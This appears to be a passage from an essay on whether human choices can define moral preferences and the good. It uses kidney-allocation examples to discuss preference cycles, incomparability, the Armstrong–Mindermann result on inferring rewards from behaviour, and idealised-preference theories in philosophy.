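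Some of these people may be responding sensibly to the wording. David Mandel has suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second. This doesn't fit well with how academics answered a second problem with the opposite wording. If they had read the numbers as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect again, but their answers moved closer to an even split.

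A model that accounts for wording can still predict people's choices accurately. But a definition of the good based on its predictions would have to specify which wording counts, and we cannot determine that from the choices themselves.

### How people say they decide

Keswani and colleagues instead asked people to explain their choices. In 2024, they interviewed 20 Americans, who imagined being on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. Each participant discussed which features should matter, then chose who should get the kidney in each of three pairs of patients. In the pair made up of A and B, 12 of the 20 chose A.

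Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a simple weight cannot represent. One thought that it mattered whether a patient had dependants but not whether they had one or two, because a child losing a parent was already enormous suffering. A model with a single weight per dependant must treat the steps from none to one and from one to two as equal. Others considered waiting time only if it came close to the 5 to 10 years that patients on dialysis survive on average. Some gave a feature more weight when the patients were similar in other respects, or considered dependants only if they were likely to be young.

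Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but then treated them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual models wrongly assume stable preferences and fixed, independent weights.

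The interviews are better evidence about how people justify their choices than about how they make them, since a person can give a sincere explanation that leaves out what influenced them. They also don't show that standard models predict badly. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, flexible models fitted to individuals were right 89% of the time on average. A modeller could also add a term for whether someone has any dependants. But some of the rules people describe cause a problem that better weights cannot fix.

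### Choices that go in a circle

One participant chose between two patients by counting the points in favour of each. Suppose someone always does this, and considers three patients with scores from 1 to 3 on each feature:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants | Time waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P beats Q on years gained and time waiting. Q beats R on years gained and dependants. R beats P on dependants and time waiting. A utility function would therefore need

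*u*(P) > *u*(Q) > *u*(R) > *u*(P),

which is impossible. Each patient beats one rival and loses to the other, so the rule doesn't give an answer if all three need the same kidney. (The same pattern can arise in a vote, even when each voter has a consistent ranking.) This person gives the same answers every time, so the predictive ceiling is 100%. Yet any model that assigns each patient a fixed number will get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

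Another participant put years of life first and looked at dependants only if the years were close. This plausible rule can also produce a cycle. If "close" means a difference of less than five years, the rule favours a patient with 10 years and two dependants over one with 14 years and one dependant, and the patient with 14 years over one with 18 years and no dependants. But it favours the patient with 18 years over the one with 10, because a difference of eight years is not close.

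A cycle in someone's answers may also be an accident. If a person has a consistent ranking of three patients but independently picks the lower-ranked one in each pair with probability *e*, the chance that their three answers form a cycle is *e*(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.14, this is about 12%. Researchers therefore need repeated choices and a model of the noise to detect real cycles.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to test whether a person has consistent rankings even though their answers vary. One assumes that the person has a single ranking but makes errors, and checks whether they follow it at least half the time for every pair. The other assumes that the person has several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. The paper notes that Michel Regenwetter and colleagues recently used tests of this kind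 and found human moral judgments to be transitive. Cycles may therefore be rare in practice, even though people describe rules that could produce them.

Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can produce a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets of answers. They tested five language models on 12 sets of questions about which violation of a moral principle was worse. The averages for four models formed a consistent ranking, but for three of them (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok) that ranking matched none of those from the separate sets. The same could happen when researchers pool answers from one person's good and bad days, or from many people.

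### Four explanations for an inconsistent answer

Suppose someone gives the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Thursday. They may have made a mistake on one of the days or changed their mind in between. They may have had no view in advance and constructed one from whatever the question brought to mind. Or perhaps A and B cannot be ranked, and the person picked one because they had to. Each explanation leads us to expect different evidence:

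| Explanation | If we repeat the question | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Occasional departures from a usual choice | New wording has no systematic effect |
| Change of mind | One switch that lasts | The person can give a reason or has learned something |
| Preference constructed by the question | Fairly steady answers if the question stays the same | A new wording or format shifts answers in a predictable direction |
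| Options that cannot be ranked | Steady or varying answers, depending on how the person picks | Slightly improving one option does not settle the choice |

A simple test can separate error from a change of mind. Suppose someone chooses A with the same probability *p* on each of three occasions, independently. The probability that their second answer differs from their first is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the probability that they change and then change back is *p*(1 − *p*). Half of all changes should therefore reverse on the next occasion, whatever *p* is, whereas hardly any should if people had changed their minds for good reasons.

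In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and to rate them again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings switched from one side of the scale to the other. After another week, 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time. The odds of switching sides were almost five times as high for ratings that had already switched once, and the researchers concluded that the changes generally did not last.

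That conclusion may be too strong. Only 12% of all ratings switched sides of the scale between the second and third occasions. By a rough calculation, this means about a third of the earlier switches were undone. We would expect half if the switches were pure noise, and almost none if they were settled changes of mind. But people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only 19% of the earlier switches. Reasons probably explain some of the switches, but not most.

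Construction is easier to demonstrate, because researchers can vary the question. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants that compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both together. Neither result is obviously the true preference. Seeing the acts side by side makes the numbers easier to compare, which some people would regard as an improvement, but it may also distract from the nature of the act.

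### Options that cannot be ranked

Someone may be unable to decide between A, who would gain 10 years and has a dependant, and B, who would gain 20 years and has none. If they thought the two claims were exactly equal, a small advantage should break the tie, so they should choose B if B would gain 21 years instead. If they still can't decide, they don't regard the claims as exactly equal.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated this as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. He denied that there must be a deeper, undiscovered fact about which is better.

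Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that we can still compare them. We can easily compare Mozart's creativity with a terrible sculptor's, and we can imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with one as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so we must be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo, even though they are not equal and neither is better. She calls them "on a par". Her premise about small improvements is open to doubt, because similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains we remove one at a time. John Broome has suggested that "better than" is vague in cases like Mozart and Michelangelo.

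A more ordinary possibility is that one patient has the stronger claim and the person doesn't know which. One extra year would not settle that doubt either, so slightly improving an option cannot show whether the person is ignorant or the options really cannot be ranked. Giving the person more information might help distinguish the two. If they know everything they consider relevant and still cannot rank A and B after a slight improvement to either, ignorance of the facts becomes a less likely explanation.

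In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi considered people who must act before they have resolved a conflict between their values. He represented such a person by a set of permissible utility functions instead of a single one. An option is acceptable if at least one of these functions ranks it highest. One option is definitely better than another only if all the functions rank it higher, which gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs of options may be left unranked.

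For example, suppose someone thinks that a dependant should count for as much as 3 to 12 extra years of life, but can't be more precise. Leaving aside the patients' other features, this gives

A: 10 years + one dependant = 13 to 22

B: 20 years + no dependants = 20.

Neither patient definitely ranks higher, and raising B's gain to 21 years doesn't change that. If B stood to gain 25 years, B would rank higher on every permissible weighting. A patient who stood to gain only 5 years and had no dependants would definitely rank below both. A partial ordering can therefore settle many cases, though not all, and a formal definition could use one by permitting either choice where the ordering doesn't rank the options.

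Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend models of this sort. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may not have a common scale on which to weigh those values. If someone without such a scale chose between A and B repeatedly and their answers varied, a standard choice model would treat the options as nearly tied. If B then improved modestly, someone who found them nearly tied should choose B noticeably more often, whereas someone who still couldn't rank them would have no reason to choose differently.

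### Money pumps

In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes argued that cyclic preferences are irrational because they expose people to guaranteed loss. Imagine that a hospital follows the counting rule above and has promised a kidney to Q. Since P beats Q, the hospital pays a small fee to reassign the kidney to P. It pays again to reassign it to R, who beats P, and a third time to reassign it to Q, who beats R. The kidney is promised to Q again, and the hospital has paid three fees with money it could have used to treat other patients.

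A hospital that foresaw the whole sequence might avoid this. It would know that moving to R would lead it on to Q, and because it prefers P to Q, it should stop at P. It would then pay only one fee, for a result it prefers to the original one.

In 2000, Włodek Rabinowicz described a pump that defeats such foresight. The hospital receives exactly three offers, and refusing one does not prevent the next. It will accept the final offer whoever has the kidney by then. So accepting the second offer means that the kidney moves twice more, while refusing means that it moves once. The hospital prefers the result of two moves, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, where the choice is between three moves and two. The hospital therefore pays three fees, even though it foresees that the kidney will end up back with Q.

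The hospital could avoid being exploited by adopting a plan and sticking to it, even when a later offer looks attractive. Some philosophers think this is rational, while others object that a person who acts against their current preference needs a better reason than having once made a plan. The exploitation argument is meant to show that the hospital's own preferences would lead it to accept each step in a series that it would reject as a whole. This holds even if nobody offers hospitals such trades.

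Gaps in a ranking create a milder version of the problem. Suppose someone can't rank giving a kidney to A against giving it to B, whether B would gain 20 years or 21. They might reassign the kidney from B to A when B would gain 21 years, then back to B after B's outlook had worsened to 20. Neither step goes against their preferences, but B has lost a year. They can prevent this by never accepting an option they rank below one they have already given up, but then their choice between two patients may depend on what they turned down earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require preferences that fit a single utility function.

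Even if money pumps prove that cyclic preferences are irrational, they do not show which preference to reverse. The hospital could break its cycle by reversing its preference for P over Q, for Q over R, or for R over P. Each reversal gives a consistent ranking with a different patient at the top. Since all three would stop the pump, choosing between them requires some other reason to think that one of the original judgments was mistaken.

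## Why predicting choices does not settle what people prefer

We can't call a choice a mistake unless we know what the person was aiming at. Suppose a model that can predict all of someone's choices predicts that they will give the kidney to patient A. They may think A ought to have it, in which case they are choosing well. Or they may think it ought to go to whoever would gain the most years, who is patient B, and mistakenly choose A because the thought of A's dependant distracts them. The model's prediction is the same in both cases, even though the person's moral preference is different.

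In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using them to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every difficulty of collecting data and making predictions, but he thought it was still far from solved. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem cannot be solved from the table alone.

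### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much the person wants it. The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into actions, including any bias, forgetfulness or bad reasoning. The person's behaviour π is the complete list of what they would do in every situation, and it is the planner's output:

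*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer knows a person's behaviour, π, perfectly and wants to find their reward function, *R*. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives. Always picking A is therefore compatible with any preferences, including a strong preference for B.

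Three pairs of planner and reward fit any behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about someone who picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | They want nothing and pick A anyway |
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do, and never make a mistake |
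| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want to do anything else, and always fail |

These accounts fit the behaviour as well as a sensible one does, though nobody would believe them. The exact opposite of the sensible account fits equally well. If a person wants A saved and chooses well, we can flip the sign of every number in the reward function and add a planner that flips the signs back before acting, and the behaviour stays the same.

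This matters to anyone acting on the person's behalf. Suppose a helper must allocate the kidney without knowing whether the person prefers A or B to have it. Giving it to A fails completely if the person prefers B. Tossing a coin results in half that loss on average, whichever patient the person prefers, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if the reward could be anything, every course of action risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

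### Why the simplest account does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its planner and reward.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour has a million characters. A planner and reward that fit the behaviour cannot together be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward also reproduces the behaviour. Each pair in the table needs only the million-character program and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does", so no other pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler.

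A sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to separate what the person wants from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and each product. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is only a conjecture, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, the absurd accounts and the sensible account's exact opposite would be only a few lines longer.

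The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible account, which would make that account the simplest. Translating programs between two languages adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. In most sciences, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually rule out the wrong theories. Here the rival accounts make identical predictions, so more data would never decide between them.

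Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as picking the highest number or reversing a sign. This limit seems fair, because ordinary programming languages meet the condition, and a language that made the sensible account very short would need a description of human error built into it. The right account would then be simplest only because the language's designer had included that description.

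### The missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) had made a similar but more optimistic argument that, with suitable extra assumptions, choices can reveal both what people prefer and how they fail to get it. Even the traditional view that people never make mistakes is an extra assumption, since choices alone do not show that it is true.

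Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is only partly right, because what a person wants is also a fact about them, and learning that they want A saved would not tell us that A ought to be saved. But we often need a standard for how people ought to reason in order to classify a choice as a mistake, and no record of behaviour contains one. There are therefore two gaps between choices and the good, one between what people do and what they prefer, and another between what they prefer and what is good.

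### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The most common assumption is that people usually do what serves their goals. This rules out the planner that ignores rewards and the one that always picks the worst action, but not the second pair in the table, since a person who wants to do exactly what they do is perfectly rational. We also have to restrict which rewards we consider, for example by assuming that people care about what happens to patients and not about which button they press.

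*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of this pair for people whose choices vary. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability, which always fits the behaviour perfectly. For someone who chooses A 67% of the time, this gives

log 0.67 − log 0.33 ≈ −0.4 − (−1.1) = 0.7,

the same difference in value that produced the 67% in the choice model for this case. In a single choice with no later consequences, this reward is therefore harmless. But suppose a doctor orders blood tests only to find out which transplant will succeed. The formula gives a high reward to ordering tests, as if the doctor enjoyed it. It would then wrongly predict that the doctor would go on ordering them after the results were already known. An experiment that changed the circumstances could expose this error, but only if we also assume that the doctor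 plans sensibly in both situations.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much it matters to assume that people are roughly rational. They simulated people moving around a grid with rewarding and harmful squares. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network had to learn from their movements both how they planned and what the rewards were. The researchers first trained one version of the network to imitate a perfect planner, while the other started with no assumption about how well people plan.

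The researchers then measured how much real reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, and how well the network predicted movements after the walls of the grid had changed. These are the results for the simulated people who planned perfectly:

| Starting point | Share of the possible reward | Movements predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
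| No assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network that predicted behaviour better had learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted. Its share of the reward was 2.6% for every type of person, which suggests that it relied on the planner to explain everything. The simulated world was simple, but it is a good test because the researchers knew the true rewards, which they could never know for real people.

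Assuming that people are roughly rational is not enough to identify their smaller errors. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. We would naturally say that the student underestimated the work. But if we model mistakes as random noise, we can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. If we assume instead that people overvalue immediate pleasure, we may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

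Inconsistent choices can be explained in two ways. If someone chooses A 67% of the time, they may always prefer A and choose the other option by mistake 33% of the time. Or their preference may change from one occasion to the next, and they may act on it correctly every time. The economist Shaowei Ke (2018) points out that both explanations seem to predict the same choices. Unstable answers are common in contested moral cases, so this ambiguity affects many of the judgments that a definition of the good would have to use.

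A weaker assumption is that people learn from experience until they choose well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that, under this assumption, people's choices generally reveal only which action they like best in each situation, not how they rank the others. Someone combining the preferences of people who disagree might need to know those rankings. Researchers can infer more with a more specific model of how choices depend on rewards, but only if the model is correct.

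Researchers can also make progress when they know what kind of error to look for. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) starts from a detailed model of how limited attention affects people's plans and estimates what they tend to overlook. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people who discount bad news about what they already believe. Researchers cannot separate this bias from people's preferences just by watching them, but they can by giving them a series of unrewarded trials. In both cases, the researchers decide in advance what the error is and use the data to measure its size. With moral choices, people often disagree about what counts as an error. If someone gives weight to a patient's obesity, assuming they are roughly rational won't show whether this is part of their moral view or a prejudice that distorts it.

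### Using people's shared views about mistakes

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Hardly anyone would say that the person whose social security number led them to bid more for the chocolate really valued it more. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. If so, researchers could ask people which influences on a choice are errors and build the answers into the model.

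This works best when agreement is strong. In the survey about self-driving cars, most participants saved women over men when they had to choose, but nearly everyone who could treat both groups equally did so. A researcher could reasonably classify the preference for women as one most people would not endorse. People were much more divided on age.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that views about rationality vary. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Judgments about which choices are mistakes can therefore be as unstable as the choices themselves,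 so a definition that relied on these judgments would have to specify whose judgments count and when.

### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out finding people's preferences by studying how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can fold, or she can call and let the better hand win the money. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it called because its estimated chance of winning was high or because it was low.

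Reading the code helps only if we know what its variables represent. Brain activity isn't labeled, so someone would have to establish which activity represents winning and which represents pleasing Bob.

Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that choices are a poor definition of values because they hide inner conflict. In one test, children point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five, and so get two. A definition based on choice would imply that they prefer fewer treats, but they probably just can't stop themselves from pointing at what they want.

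Sotala suggests that the brain learns which situations tend to lead to rewards, such as food, affection or relief from fear. It groups similar situations under concepts and attaches good or bad feelings to those concepts, which are then the person's values. To learn someone's values, an observer would identify what their brain finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to predict how they would rank new outcomes.

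Studies of the brain distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it, and a person can crave something they don't enjoy. This distinction gives researchers something to measure other than behaviour, but they still need a normative assumption about which of the two to count. Sotala mainly counts liking, on the intuition that it is closer to what matters to us, and calls this choice preliminary. A brain scan could show that a person wants something without liking it, but not whether the wanting or the liking reflects what they really value.

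The proposal is also harder to apply to moral preferences than to treats. A doctor may feel warmly towards one patient and still judge that the other should get the kidney. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that most moral judgments come from quick feelings of approval or disapproval. But Sotala acknowledges that the framework would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments. It also does not fully explain inner conflict, and it was not yet specific enough to make new, testable predictions. June Ku has since worked out a formal method for reading values from a complete model of a brain.

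### Inferring values from other values

Sotala also points out that past choices do not show how a preference should apply to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners control of all the airspace above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court restricted that right, presumably because planes flying overhead did little harm to what landowners cared about. Someone who knew only that people had supported the old rule could not have predicted the change.

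De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that we make such predictions by working out why people value things. Most of us can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if they have never met one, because a scorpion would threaten their health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu vaccine, we can infer that she values avoiding flu. The value of an outcome *o* is then

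*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes,

where *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome is the difference *o* makes to the value they expect from that outcome. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and health a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 40% to 10%. The vaccine has no value in itself, so its value is

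(0.1 × −10) − (0.4 × −10) = −1 + 4 = 3.

If she learned that she was already immune, its value would fall to zero. The same method could help with kidney allocation. If someone favours patients with dependants because children suffer when they lose a parent, we can predict that this person will give less weight to a dependant who is a healthy adult. A model with a fixed weight per dependant would not predict this.

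De Font-Reaulx's method is a good way to extend values we already know, but it does not avoid the theorem. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values, flu is worth 10 and the vaccine −3, and all the values still fit the formula. We reject this account because we assume she gets the vaccine to obtain something she wants. De Font-Reaulx accepts that the method assumes this kind of rationality and uses prior information about people's beliefs and values. For example, someone who picks up a can of anchovies may have mistaken it for tuna, and this explanation is more likely if we already know they hate anchovies.

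### Armstrong's programme

Armstrong later proposed a way to build a person's utility function from what goes on in their mind. It starts with partial preferences, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor," which compare two situations that differ in one respect within the person's mental picture of the world. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

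Nobody has thought about every comparison, so the method also includes the answers a person would give to short hypothetical questions. The questions must be short because a long or leading one could create the preference it was meant to detect. The observer then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or less biased, and these meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the others.

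The method has no separate category for morality. In the post *“Moral” as a preference label*, Armstrong explains that people label some of their preferences "moral" and usually want those to count for more. The extra weight should therefore come from the person's own meta-preferences. Suppose someone's partial preferences about the two patients have these weights:

| Reason | Favours | Weight | Labelled moral? |
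|---|---|---|---|
| A has a dependant | A | 4 | Yes |
| A has waited longer | A | 2 | Yes |
| B would gain more years | B | 4 | Yes |
| B reminds them of a friend | B | 3 | No |

Without the label, B wins by 7 to 6. If the person wants moral reasons to count double, A wins by 12 to 11. Armstrong hopes the method will be robust enough that borderline labels make little difference, but a single label could decide a close case like this one.

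The resulting utility function covers everything the person wants, so it is not quite what a science of moral preferences needs. If someone gives morality little weight, their utility function would too. To recover their moral preferences, we would have to keep only the reasons they consider moral, which here favour A by 6 to 4. Armstrong also accepts that the method would correct preferences based on false beliefs but would preserve bigotry that did not depend on such beliefs.

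Some partial preferences are hard to extend to new cases. A person may want more happy experiences in the world, but to apply this preference to an unfamiliar creature, the observer would have to know whether it is conscious. People may also object to any list of values that somebody else has calculated for them. Armstrong aims for an adequate result that avoids disasters rather than a perfect one, and the programme does not assume that each person already has a true utility function.

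### Are there exact preferences to find?

Charlie Steiner defends a stronger view in *Goodhart: Endgame*. Steiner argues that even if we knew the exact state of someone's brain, we could describe what they want in several ways, and more than one description might be acceptable. On this view, we can compare the descriptions only with each other and with how the person wants to be interpreted. We should not treat them as competing guesses about a single true set of values.

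Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour is not enough to identify a person's preferences. This does not establish Steiner's view, because there could still be a definite fact about those preferences that other evidence could reveal. The proposals for looking inside the brain give the view more support, since each depends on a choice about which mental processes to count as values. The view also fits the people who could not rank A and B and would not have been helped by more information.

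An account of what someone prefers can be bad even if there are no true preferences and no single best account of them. If someone pulls their hand out of a fire, screams and begs for help, an account on which they love being burned is bad by any standard we have reason to use. The acceptable accounts would presumably match on such cases, and on a patient who is better off in every respect that people care about. They would differ on whether a person's concern for time on the waiting list is a moral conviction or a habit picked up from standing in queues.

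Steiner expects the accounts to diverge most in circumstances far from ordinary life, where the idea of a person's preferences may stop making sense. A formal definition of the good would have to cover at least some of those circumstances. We could leave the answer open wherever acceptable accounts disagree, as a partial ordering does, or choose one account. Steiner would let people's preferences about how they want to be interpreted guide the choice, and accepts that this is circular because we would have to interpret those preferences too.

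## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

Even if an observer knew exactly what everyone preferred, few people would define the good by those preferences as they stand. Two doctors, for example, might both give the kidney to patient A. The first thinks patient B's body would reject the organ, but only because a laboratory has mixed up two blood samples. The second knows all the medical facts but dislikes people of B's religion. A definition based on uncorrected preferences would give both doctors' support for A the same weight as anyone else's.

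The first doctor is easy to correct. After hearing about the samples, they would probably switch to B and agree that they had been mistaken. The second isn't missing any fact about the case, so it is less obvious what to tell them. Philosophers who define the good in terms of preferences therefore usually start from idealised preferences, meaning what a person would prefer under improved conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. They disagree about which improvements to include, and some would correct the first doctor but not the second.

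### Ideal observers and informed desires

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) sets some of the strictest conditions. Applied to rightness, Firth's account is that an act is right if every possible ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Such an observer would know about the blood samples and have no special dislike of anyone's religion, so neither doctor's reason for choosing A would influence them. They would still have to weigh B's ten extra years against A's dependant and longer wait. If two ideal observers weighed these considerations differently and approved of different choices, neither choice would be right under this definition.

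Richard Brandt tried to avoid building values into the test. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant available information. Roughly, an act is right if it fits the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in. In the kidney case, we would ask which allocation rule such people would support, knowing they might one day need a kidney.

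The second doctor's dislike might come from one bad experience in childhood and fade as the doctor learned more about people of B's religion. If it didn't fade, it would count as rational. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones, because it works by conditioning instead of deliberation. This seems right. Someone who watched enough footage of transplant operations might become too revolted to want anyone to have a transplant. The footage would be accurate, but it would not have given them a reason to oppose transplants.

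### Advice from a better-informed self

Becoming fully informed may also change what a person wants. For example, a fully informed person has no use for more information, although their earlier self might badly need it. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want it, if that version were to find itself in their actual situation.

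Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Experience can confirm the advice. Another traveller in the same condition, Tad, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless.

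Moral preferences have no such simple test, because a doctor who gives the kidney to the wrong patient may not feel any worse for it. The adviser also doesn't settle who should get the kidney, because A's informed self would presumably want A to want it, and B's would presumably want B to want it. Railton defines rightness separately, as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and all the facts were vividly known. B's interest in 20 more years would then be weighed against A's interest in 10 and whatever A's dependant stands to lose. Time already spent waiting would matter only through its effects, as in Bentham's calculation.

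Counting interests equally stops the second doctor from giving B's less weight, but this requirement does not come from giving anyone more information. Railton acknowledges that it belongs to a particular moral theory, and that adding up interests requires a strong assumption about how to compare them between people.

### What we would value and what reason requires

The philosopher David Lewis (1999) offers a more general formula in *Dispositional theories of value*, where something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we have imagined it as fully as possible. Fairness to people who have waited would therefore be a value if we would want to care about it after vividly imagining what it is like to wait and be passed over. Longer life could be a value too, so the formula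 does not settle the choice between A and B.

Lewis asks who "we" refers to in the formula. If the doctors would respond differently even under ideal conditions, the same thing might be a value for one and not for the other. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) describes this possible lack of convergence as a recurring problem for such theories.

Michael Smith looks for a stronger kind of agreement. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Smith proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One such principle might be that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is desirable, at least when nothing outweighs it. Someone who knew these facts but had no desire to help would be irrational, much like someone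 who wants an end but not the means to it. Smith's later version, in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value* (2004), treats the judgment that something is desirable as a belief about what one would want in a state beyond any criticism from reason.

If Smith is right, the second doctor may be reasoning badly even with all the medical facts. But to choose between A and B, we would need valid principles that lead from the patients' records to a verdict. Smith does not claim to have shown that such principles exist. If none exist, every judgment that an act is right is strictly false, unless we revise what we mean by "right".

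### Reflective equilibrium

These definitions describe an endpoint but no practical way to reach it. John Rawls described a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) in which people start with their considered moral judgments, look for principles that would explain them, and adjust both until the two agree. The result is called reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version, the judgments and principles must also fit the person's scientific and philosophical beliefs.

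Suppose someone holds that a kidney should always go to the patient who would gain the most years of life. They then think it would be unfair to pass over a patient who has waited ten years for one who joined the list yesterday but would gain a month more. They can give up this judgment or amend the principle, perhaps by letting waiting time decide whenever the gains are close. But as we saw with dependants, a rule of that form can rank one patient above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, so they will have to revise their views again.

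In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose a version of this method for research on human morality and the design of ethical software. Researchers first write moral principles as logic, formulas or code, and measure the judgments of representative samples of experts and the public. They then compare the principles with the judgments on test cases and revise whichever they decide is at fault. They repeat this as they find new cases.

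In one of their examples, an algorithm gives priority to kidney patients in better general health. When researchers run it on patient data, they find that this seemingly reasonable principle disadvantages poorer people, who tend to have more illnesses. They would then revise the principle and test it again. Researchers refined the hybrid model of the Moral Machine data in a similar way, but they only changed the model to fit people's judgments and never rejected a judgment because it conflicted with a principle.

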